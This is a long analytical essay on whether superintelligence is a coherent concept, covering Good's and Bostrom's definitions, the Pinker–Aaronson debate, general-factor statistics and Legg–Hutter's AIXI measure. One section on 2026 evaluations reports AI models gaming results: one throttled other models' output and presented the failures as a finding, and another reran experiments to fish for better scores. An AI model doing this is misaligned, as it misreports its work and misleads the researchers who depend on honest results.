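# Qualitative superintelligence: whether the concept is coherent without omniscience or omnipotence

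## What do people mean by superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a system, so far hypothetical, that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, from proving theorems to running a company. People who fear that humanity will lose control of its machines usually have a superintelligence in mind, and so do many who hope that machines will cure most diseases. Some critics, including the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, think the idea is too confused to support either the fear or the hope. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition.

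The oldest definition of superintelligence still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines that are better designers. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

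Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one of those intellectual activities, designing machines. A machine that was far better at this than every engineer would set off the same explosion even if it wrote poetry badly. Good still required superiority at all intellectual activities, and that requirement causes much of the later trouble with the concept.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened Good's definition. His tentative version, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covers any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A domain is a class of problems on which performance can be compared, such as chess or forecasting elections. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, which Good's definition did not, and "of interest" excludes problems nobody cares about. Bostrom also leaves open what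 the system is made of and whether it has conscious experience. Superhuman skill in a single domain does not qualify. *AI as IA* gives the examples of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi.

Bostrom then divided the idea into three forms, and the Effective Altruism Forum has a one-line definition of each. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a system that does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. By "much" Bostrom meant several powers of ten. A mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a system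 that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares this with baking. One baker can be better than another by baking cakes faster, baking more of them, or baking better ones. The guide also questions whether the collective form belongs in the list, since adding minds looks more like a way to get faster or better results than a separate way of being intelligent. The speed and collective forms are fairly easy to picture because they multiply something familiar. With quality there is nothing obvious to multiply, and it is hard to say what would make a mind better in kind.

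More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) proposed a far more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They reserve the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, and a team free to use any technology could in theory build a superintelligence and give it the problem. They think current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

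Good's definition compares the machine with a single clever person, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with roughly an entire research field. A machine could outdo any individual at everything on the list and still do worse than the field, so two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may have different comparisons in mind.

### A ladder of performance

"Greatly exceeds" is vague, and one attempt to tidy it up has been influential among people who work on AI safety. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), grades a machine's performance within a domain on five rungs:

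- **Subhuman:** worse than most people.
- **Par-human:** roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
- **Weakly superhuman:** usually ahead of everybody, and always ahead of most.
- **Strongly superhuman:** ahead of everybody by a significant margin.
- **Optimal:** nothing could do better.

Arbital defines a superintelligence as something that is, in every cognitive domain, either strongly superhuman or at least optimal. The second option matters for tasks like tic-tac-toe. The game is a draw if both players avoid mistakes, and an attentive adult can avoid them every time, so no mind can beat that adult. People have already reached the game's ceiling, the best performance any mind could achieve. Tic-tac-toe therefore has no headroom, meaning no distance between the best human performance and the ceiling.

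Taken literally, Good's definition describes something that cannot exist, because tic-tac-toe is an intellectual activity and nothing can far surpass a person who already plays it perfectly. The same problem applies to AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", a description used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Defenders mostly know this. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* acknowledges that "an AI that can far outdo humans in all areas" is only a "useful shortcut". Arbital's second option fixes the definition and gives up almost nothing important, because nobody's hopes or fears about AI depend on tic-tac-toe.

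A superintelligence could not improve on the best human play within the rules of the game, but it would have plenty of room to do better outside them. If it badly wanted to beat a real opponent, for instance, it might sabotage them. Whether people have already reached a domain's ceiling can therefore depend on where one draws the domain's boundary, and a critic and a defender may draw it in different places.

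The ladder has a flaw that Arbital's entry does not discuss. Four of the rungs compare a machine with people, but the top one compares it with the best possible performance. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe therefore counts as both optimal and par-human, which is harmless. The problem arises in domains where the best people come very close to perfect performance without reaching it. No machine can beat them by a significant margin there, so a superintelligence would have to be perfect to qualify. That is a strange requirement in the domains where it has the least to add. "Optimal or nearly so" would be a better top rung.

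### Empty, or a god?

Pinker made the best-known complaint about the concept in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets with no single quantity behind them, and that the notion of an artificial general intelligence is "barely coherent". He also mocks the image of a machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". Omniscience means knowing every truth, including those about the future. Omnipotence means being able to bring about any outcome or, on a more modest reading, any possible outcome. An older complaint is that "smarter in every way" repeats the word it ought to explain. Together, these complaints leave defenders of the concept with a definition that is either circular or describes an omniscient, omnipotent being.

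The circularity objection has limited force against Good and Bostrom because both define superintelligence by performance, and one can find out who wins at chess or forecasts elections better without a theory of intelligence. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took a similar position in 1976. According to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he thought intelligence was meaningless without "a specification of a domain of thought and action". But definitions based on performance would not have satisfied him, because he thought the domains themselves resist measurement.

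The complaint is stronger against definitions by analogy. The same paper lists one from the philosopher David Chalmers, of an AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines computers climbing a single scale at two points a year, reaching the level of rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035 and Einstein in 2120. These comparisons help only if such a scale exists and distances along it are meaningful, which Pinker denies.

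One contributor to *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum discussion, defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start, lazy competitors and cheating. Likewise, attributing General Lee's victories to intelligence rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. This seems right, but we can also time the cheetah on another day, and the explanation of Lee's victories needs a similar independent test. If the battles are the only evidence of his intelligence, then his intelligence doesn't explain why he won them.

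Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* raises a different charge of circularity against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason objects that if steering is part of the definition, every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent, and the danger follows from a choice of words. Google Maps, for example, predicts commute times but cannot clear the traffic. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* replies that an engine is anything that does an engine's work, whatever its insides look like, and that Yudkowsky and Soares have no quarrel with people who prefer another meaning of "intelligence". That is fair, provided they then show from evidence that the machines people actually build will steer.

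None of these definitions includes knowing everything or being able to do anything. Genewein and colleagues state outright that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit every system. Arbital agrees, but warns that having limits does not make a system safe, just as a flame-retardant suit is no protection against a supernova even though a supernova is not infinitely hot. *superintelligence is not omniscience* offers a more useful example: an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed. It would be ignorant of a great many things but still far more capable than humanity.

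Disclaimers are easy to make, however, and Pinker's complaint is largely about scenarios. He argues in Popular Science that in the stories that alarm people, humans are clever enough to build an omniscient and omnipotent machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested. A writer can define superintelligence modestly and still assume omniscience or omnipotence in a later argument, so the arguments need to be checked to see whether they still work when the machine has limits.

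### Four meanings of "coherent"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "coherent", as Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discovered in 2022. Aaronson had been using it to mean that we could recognise superintelligence if we saw it. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, Pinker grants that we can define superintelligence, just as we can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and that we might even recognise it, but he denies that this makes it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". They had spent part of the debate answering different questions, and there are at least four to distinguish.

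In one sense, an idea is coherent if it is free of contradiction. A square circle is incoherent in this sense, at least in ordinary geometry, because the corners of a square are further from its centre than the sides are. But Aaronson notes that this depends on what "circle" means. If distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical steps, as for a taxi on a street grid, the points at distance 1 from the centre satisfy |x| + |y| = 1 and form a square standing on its corner. "Better than people at everything" is similar. It is contradictory because people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the definition is easy to fix. Contradiction is harder to rule out when two minds each beat the other at something. Questions about this first sense of coherence include whether one of those minds can still be smarter overall, whether a mathematical measure could settle that, and whether comparison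 with people alone would be enough.

For Aaronson, a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine passes, because anyone could describe what it would look like for a wheel to turn forever and drive a mill without fuel. He would recognise superintelligence in a mind that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Pinker distrusts this criterion because it mixes the subjective and the hypothetical, and jokes that he would also recognise a square circle, by its four equal sides and its points all equidistant from the centre. Aaronson replies that an employee whose boss demanded a square circle by morning would have no idea what to make. For superintelligence, it is hard to say what a difference in kind would look like to less intelligent observers, and whom to compare the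 machine with once people use AI to do their own thinking.

A machine can also be physically impossible even if its description is consistent. The description of a perpetual motion machine contains no contradiction, but conservation of energy rules the machine out. An omniscient machine may well be physically impossible too, which is why limits on prediction and power matter so much to the debate. Those limits might still allow a machine that is merely superhuman. Whether they do depends on how far it is possible to surpass the best people, which one can try to measure, at least in forecasting.

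Finally, a concept can be useful because it helps explain or predict things. Physical possibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Genewein and colleagues usefully treat a theoretical agent that no computer could run as an upper limit that real machines can approach. Pinker offers "superpower" as a concept that is useless even though some superpowers are possible. We know what Superman can do and would recognise him at once, and engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, each with its own technology. A general theory of superpower would not have helped them build any of these machines. Pinker expects "superintelligence" to be just as useless.

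Aaronson replies by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that a single device could play music, keep a calendar, send messages to friends and do difficult calculations. The doubt would have been sensible but wrong, because one computer can run any program. The analogy helps the defender only if the different uses of intelligence have a comparable common basis. Even if they do not, a word for machines that outperform us in nearly every area might still be useful to people who have to plan for them. Whether AI safety needs such a word is a separate question from whether psychology does.

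## Can one mind be smarter than another overall?

In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, a definition that most defenders of superintelligence would accept. Whether a basketball strategy is smart depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and a play that works under professional rules can fail under college ones. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that we should expect better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

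A strategy is only smart relative to a goal, but the player who chooses it may be able to pursue many goals. Someone who understands basketball can learn the college rules in an afternoon, and could probably lose on purpose more convincingly than a beginner. How many goals one ability can serve is an empirical question that Pinker's definition doesn't settle.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing animals. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says that science has no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do nothing as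 well as a specialist. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects that with AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better".

Kelly's two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If "smarter than humans" had no meaning, there would be nothing to predict. Yet he predicts that no single system will outdo us at everything, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

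The trade-offs are real, but they mostly constrain designs with the same budget. A superintelligence would only have to beat people, not every specialised machine, and people also face trade-offs, with a brain that uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. A general system can also use specialised ones, so an AI that can run a chess program can play chess as well as the program does. Perhaps nobody had built an all-purpose machine because there was little reason to. Pinker asked in 2022 who cares whether the best autonomous driver would also be a good babysitter. But by 2026 AI companies were selling single models for mathematics, programming and office work, so there was a market for generality, at least for mental tasks.

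### The general factor

The writer Sarah Constantin noticed that Pinker himself defends a measure of general intelligence. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor *g* and estimate it as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Aaronson reports that Constantin asked why *g* wouldn't still make sense well beyond the highest level yet seen in a human.

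Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among people, within the narrow human range. He likened it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system too, but this doesn't explain how engines work or help anybody build a "supervehicle". He also pointed out that by the 1970s simple programs could beat people at several parts of an IQ test. They could repeat very long strings of digits, for example, but this brought them no closer to driving a car or curing cancer.

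Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose two tests have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best single summary of the two scores then captures a share of (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75%, and even two unrelated tests give 50%. Since one can always extract a summary, the important discovery about people is that *r* is well above zero. But *r* describes only the population that took the tests. Among people, a good memory for digits goes with other abilities, perhaps because healthy brains do most things better, but a 1970s computer program could have that memory without any of the other abilities.

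Pinker is right that *g* cannot be extended to minds of a different build. He makes the same point with a comparison to Superman. Steroids can make an athlete both faster and stronger, but no dose will produce X-ray vision. Still, *g* is evidence against the view that the human mind is a collection of unrelated abilities, so "smarter overall" has a rough meaning within our own species.

Defenders of superintelligence don't have to rely on *g*. The reference entry *general intelligence* treats general intelligence as a separate concept from *g*, and claims that human intelligence applies to far more problems than chimpanzee intelligence does. People worked out how to send probes to other planets, although they still can't reverse a strong cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to work in only one direction. Two species can differ in this breadth even if no single set of tests suits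 both.

AI models have a general factor too. Krakauer treated 19 language models as though they were people taking five tests, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten tests. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models and found that the best description combined a general factor with a separate factor for each test.

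These numbers are less impressive than they look. As Krakauer notes, models are not a random sample of minds. Each is meant to improve on the last, so later models are better at everything than early ones, which would produce a strong general factor even if the abilities had no common source. Companies also train their models on much the same text and tune them for the same tests.

The factor may weaken as training methods diverge. On a set of four tests, Krakauer's factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun training some models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Hardy and colleagues, who have much more data, find that the gains larger models make on one test can come with worse performance on another.

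### Supersized machines

The best-known reply to the many-dimensions objection is a parody published on 1 April 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". People who talk about supersized machines have no particular measure in mind, the argument goes, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, just as lamp posts, according to a footnote, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

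The joke works because cargo ships are obviously larger than sailors. A ship is both heavier and greater in volume, so we can call it larger without choosing between the two measures. An argument that would rule out large ships must be mistaken, and its error is to assume that there can be no clear cases without a single scale.

But size is an unusually favorable example because it has only a few measures and geometry links them. If a shape doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its volume grows eightfold. Nothing comparable links skill at algebra to skill at comforting a child. Kelly chose a harder example when he said that we have no good way to tell whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. The aircraft is obviously larger, but a cucumber is made of living cells, so it is much less obvious which is more complex. Garfinkel and colleagues show that a machine could be smarter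 than us even if intelligence has many dimensions, but their parody gives no reason to think that most measures of intelligence rise together, as measures of size do.

### Winning on every count

The cargo ship is an example of dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. Here are three imaginary agents, with marks out of ten:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Forecasting | Negotiation |
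|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Machine | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Ana and Ben have no natural ranking, because which of them is smarter overall depends on how much mathematics counts. If all four abilities count equally, Ben wins by 24 points to 23. If mathematics counts double, Ana wins by 32 to 29.

The machine beats both of them under any set of weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. The marks don't have to be comparable across columns either, because dominance only requires that we can tell who is better at each thing. We could grade forecasting on a completely different scale, and the machine would still dominate if the three agents stayed in the same order.

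A superintelligence would be a mind that surpasses humans in every cognitive domain. "Smarter than humans" is therefore meaningful even if Pinker and Kelly are right that we cannot rank all minds on a single scale.

Dominance is easy to lose, though. If we add a column for calming a frightened toddler and the machine scores 2 there while Ana scores 6, it no longer dominates her. The longer the list of abilities, the more likely this is. Suppose two minds are equally likely to win each column, and the results are independent. The chance that a particular one of them wins all four columns is 1 in 16, and with twenty columns it falls to about one in a million. The odds are much better if abilities rise together, or if one mind starts with a large lead. A general factor is therefore a reason to expect dominance, even though it fails as a scale for measuring minds of every kind.

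Bostrom's definition avoids the toddler problem by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains, but that means we have to count domains again. Chess, Go and shogi could be three domains or one, and a machine's few failures could make up 2% of the list or 20%, depending on how finely we divide the things it does well.

The relation "better in virtually all domains" can be circular. Suppose ten systems are ranked from first to tenth in one domain, and in each new domain every system drops one place except the last, which moves to the top. Across ten domains, each system beats the one originally ranked just below it in nine, and the system that began last also beats the one that began first in nine. But each of those wins is by a single place. Bostrom also requires that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed human performance, and it is much harder to construct a circle from wins by large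 margins.

### How uneven was AI in late 2026?

The AI systems of late 2026 were far ahead of most people in some domains and unreliable in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and had helped solve open problems in mathematics. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software.

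The gap between those two percentages is limited evidence that the system is uneven relative to people, because a test can be hard for everyone. Showing that requires a human standard. Scores also depend on the set-up. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard software for connecting models to the test.

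In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on office tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where they work, by the criteria it applies to employees. The best two, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, a mistake that a competent junior researcher should catch.

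Epoch's test of original research gave a starker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch chose a recent training technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, mostly by borrowing from older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

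The comparison is harsh because the researchers picked a human idea that had already worked. Many good scientists would also have failed to find it in 3,000 chip-hours. But a superintelligence has to outperform the best people, so the harsh comparison is the relevant one, and these two models fell well short of that standard.

A month later the evidence pointed the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work had probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that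 Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

The two findings are compatible because a model that cannot carry a project from first idea to honest result can still do most of the steps in between quickly. So an AI could set off Good's intelligence explosion despite glaring weaknesses in other areas.

The leading models also show that Ana and Ben are realistic. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, by 166 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so neither model dominates the other. The overall order also depends on the mix of tests. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses an index with a different mix and places Astra five points behind Fable 5.1.

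### Who chooses the domains?

Unevenness might be temporary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that unevenness will last. They use "strange intelligence" to mean a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that doesn't follow the human pattern. This mixture can occur within a single domain, as when an image classifier recognises thousands of objects but mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle.

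Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't take such mistakes as proof of stupidity. People fall for optical illusions, and that might look just as ridiculous to a mind immune to them. They would like to abandon the idea of a ladder from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They argue that as long as machines and brains have different architectures, people will probably keep some advantages, so a system is unlikely to beat us at virtually every intellectual task.

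The argument establishes less than this. A different architecture gives good reason to expect a different profile of strengths and weaknesses, but a very uneven profile can still lie entirely above ours. Similarly, Lesotho is rugged, but its lowest point is higher than any mountain in Britain. To show that the "virtually all" condition will never be met, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would need reasons to think that particular human strengths will stay out of AI's reach. They mention manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes, but these are current weaknesses of AI that are not obviously permanent.

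AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* suggests that an AI's few remaining weaknesses wouldn't matter much. Chimpanzees are better than people at some mental tasks, yet they survive because people let them. One person who replied to the newsletter predicts that even very capable AIs will still do things that look "incredibly dumb", but may learn to work around their weaknesses, as people turn on the light before they enter a dark room. If so, failures in a laboratory could overstate how often a system fails in practice.

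Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger argument about the list of domains itself. They write that any formula that gives a mind an intelligence score of 3.56 will have an equally plausible rival that gives a very different score, because there is no neutral way to divide up and weight all the possible goals and environments. Lists made by humans favour human talents, and rarely include detecting electric fields in water or talking to dolphins by echolocation. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" at least makes this bias explicit, since the domains are those that interest humans.

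However, a list of abilities can depend on our interests without being arbitrary. Someone who fears a machine takeover would include more hacking and persuasion, and less graphic design, than an employer who wants to replace office workers. We also have to choose whether to include grasping objects with five fingers, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel count as a use of intelligence. If we include it, an AI that had taken over all the work of theoretical physics could still fail to qualify as superintelligent because its robots were clumsy. A definition restricted to intellectual work would exclude grasping.

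Lists also change as machines improve. People once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, but stopped after computers mastered it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its office test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, so the 65% average leaves out one of the model's successes. There are good practical reasons to retire an easy test, but a list that loses each task once AI can do it will always make AI look as if it has far to go. A fair test of "virtually all domains" would fix the list in advance or use a formula that covers every possible environment, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed.

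## Can a mathematical measure say what "smarter" means?

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what existing definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research had in common. They settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this phrase into a formula. The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate and fixes how much each one counts, so if it works, nobody has to argue about whether chess and Go are one domain or two.

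### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

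The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can dominate the overall score. The goal is part of the environment, since the environment determines what earns a reward. Pinker's basketball player, who might want to win or to lose, is therefore treated as one agent in two environments, and both count toward the agent's score.

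K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high K because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 30-bit environment less than one billionth.

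Legg and Hutter justify the preference for short programs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Suppose an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Adding 2 each time gives 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth is 58. We mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

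*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One good reason to be uneasy about that appeal is that a realistic simulation of a hospital would take an enormously long program. Running a hospital well would therefore add almost nothing to an agent's score, while spotting that a light flashes on every second turn would add a lot.

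Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. Because of the weights, the basic learner gets the higher score. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but would miss even trivial patterns in all the others. That ranking seems right for a measure of general intelligence, though few people would find the basic learner useful.

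### AIXI, the agent at the top

In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K). After every observation, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted well. It then calculates the probability of every possible future course of the interaction and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

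No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate K in general. Trying every program in order of length until one produces the right output doesn't always work, because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. A short program that has been running for a year might still finish with the right answer. Even if K were available, AIXI's planning would take far too long. The score can't be calculated exactly either, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The natural approach is to sample environments by generating random programs and see how an agent performs in them.

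AIXI is close to omniscient in one respect, since its definition assumes that it can work out what any program would eventually do. But it starts out not knowing which environment it is in, and this ignorance can be fatal. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Any intelligent player will soon say "Yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say "No" in that round and survive.

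AIXI is therefore best on average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised system may also beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI isn't omnipotent either, since it can only choose from the actions its environment allows. This partly answers the objection that a superintelligence must be godlike, because even AIXI, which ranks highest on this scale and is impossible to build, can be ignorant and unlucky.

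### Change the computer, change the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A maze might take three lines of code in one programming language and thirty in another, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, the computer on which they measure K. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

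Here is a toy case with two agents and three environments:

| Environment | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Auction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Code-breaking | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and A wins by 0.575 to 0.375. Machine 2 reverses the weights, and B wins by about 0.56 to 0.31. Each agent's behavior is the same in both cases. If one of them had dominated the other, it would have won on both machines.

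Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the rankings, but they expected the choice between two simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The reference machine is a parameter, and in 2015 Hutter helped to show how much depends on it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free".

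In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with AIXI on an ordinary reference machine and suppose that its first action is to go left. They then construct an environment in which going left first brings no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured on that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

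AIXI can also go wrong if its own beliefs come from a strange reference machine. For any computable routine, such as sitting still, there is a machine that gives great weight to worlds in which any departure from the routine ends all reward. With that machine, AIXI will follow the routine for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. If the routine is bad enough, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Every computable routine also comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

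Experience largely corrects these odd beliefs in a system that only makes predictions, because the system sees what happens next whatever it guessed. Changing the reference machine adds no more than a fixed number of mistakes. An agent that chooses its own actions can keep the beliefs, because if it never leaves its routine, it never discovers that leaving would have been safe.

A possible remedy is to force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss a version of AIXI that does this, and its performance approaches the best possible on average, whichever machine it uses. However, it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where every available action is equally bad, because any action is then optimal.

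Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which a defender would need in order to rule these machines out as freakish. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The requirement could also let in machines like these. In Leike and Hutter's construction, a machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine whenever its expected reward is above 0.001 can run any ordinary program with only about ten extra bits.

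These worst-case results show that some machine will reverse a ranking. They don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as smarter than a mouse. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine had little effect on how their own simple agents ranked. But the formula now depends on a judgment about which machines are natural, and it was meant to make such judgments unnecessary.

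Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe their use of the score as "not literal". They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general system on it. This is sensible advice for building AI, but as a definition it again depends on who decides what is interesting.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so dropping the weights and looking only for dominance would not rank any agent above another. For any agent, there is an environment that gives full reward for acting as that agent does and nothing for departing from it. A machine can dominate people only across a narrower set of environments, which someone has to choose.

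### No free lunch

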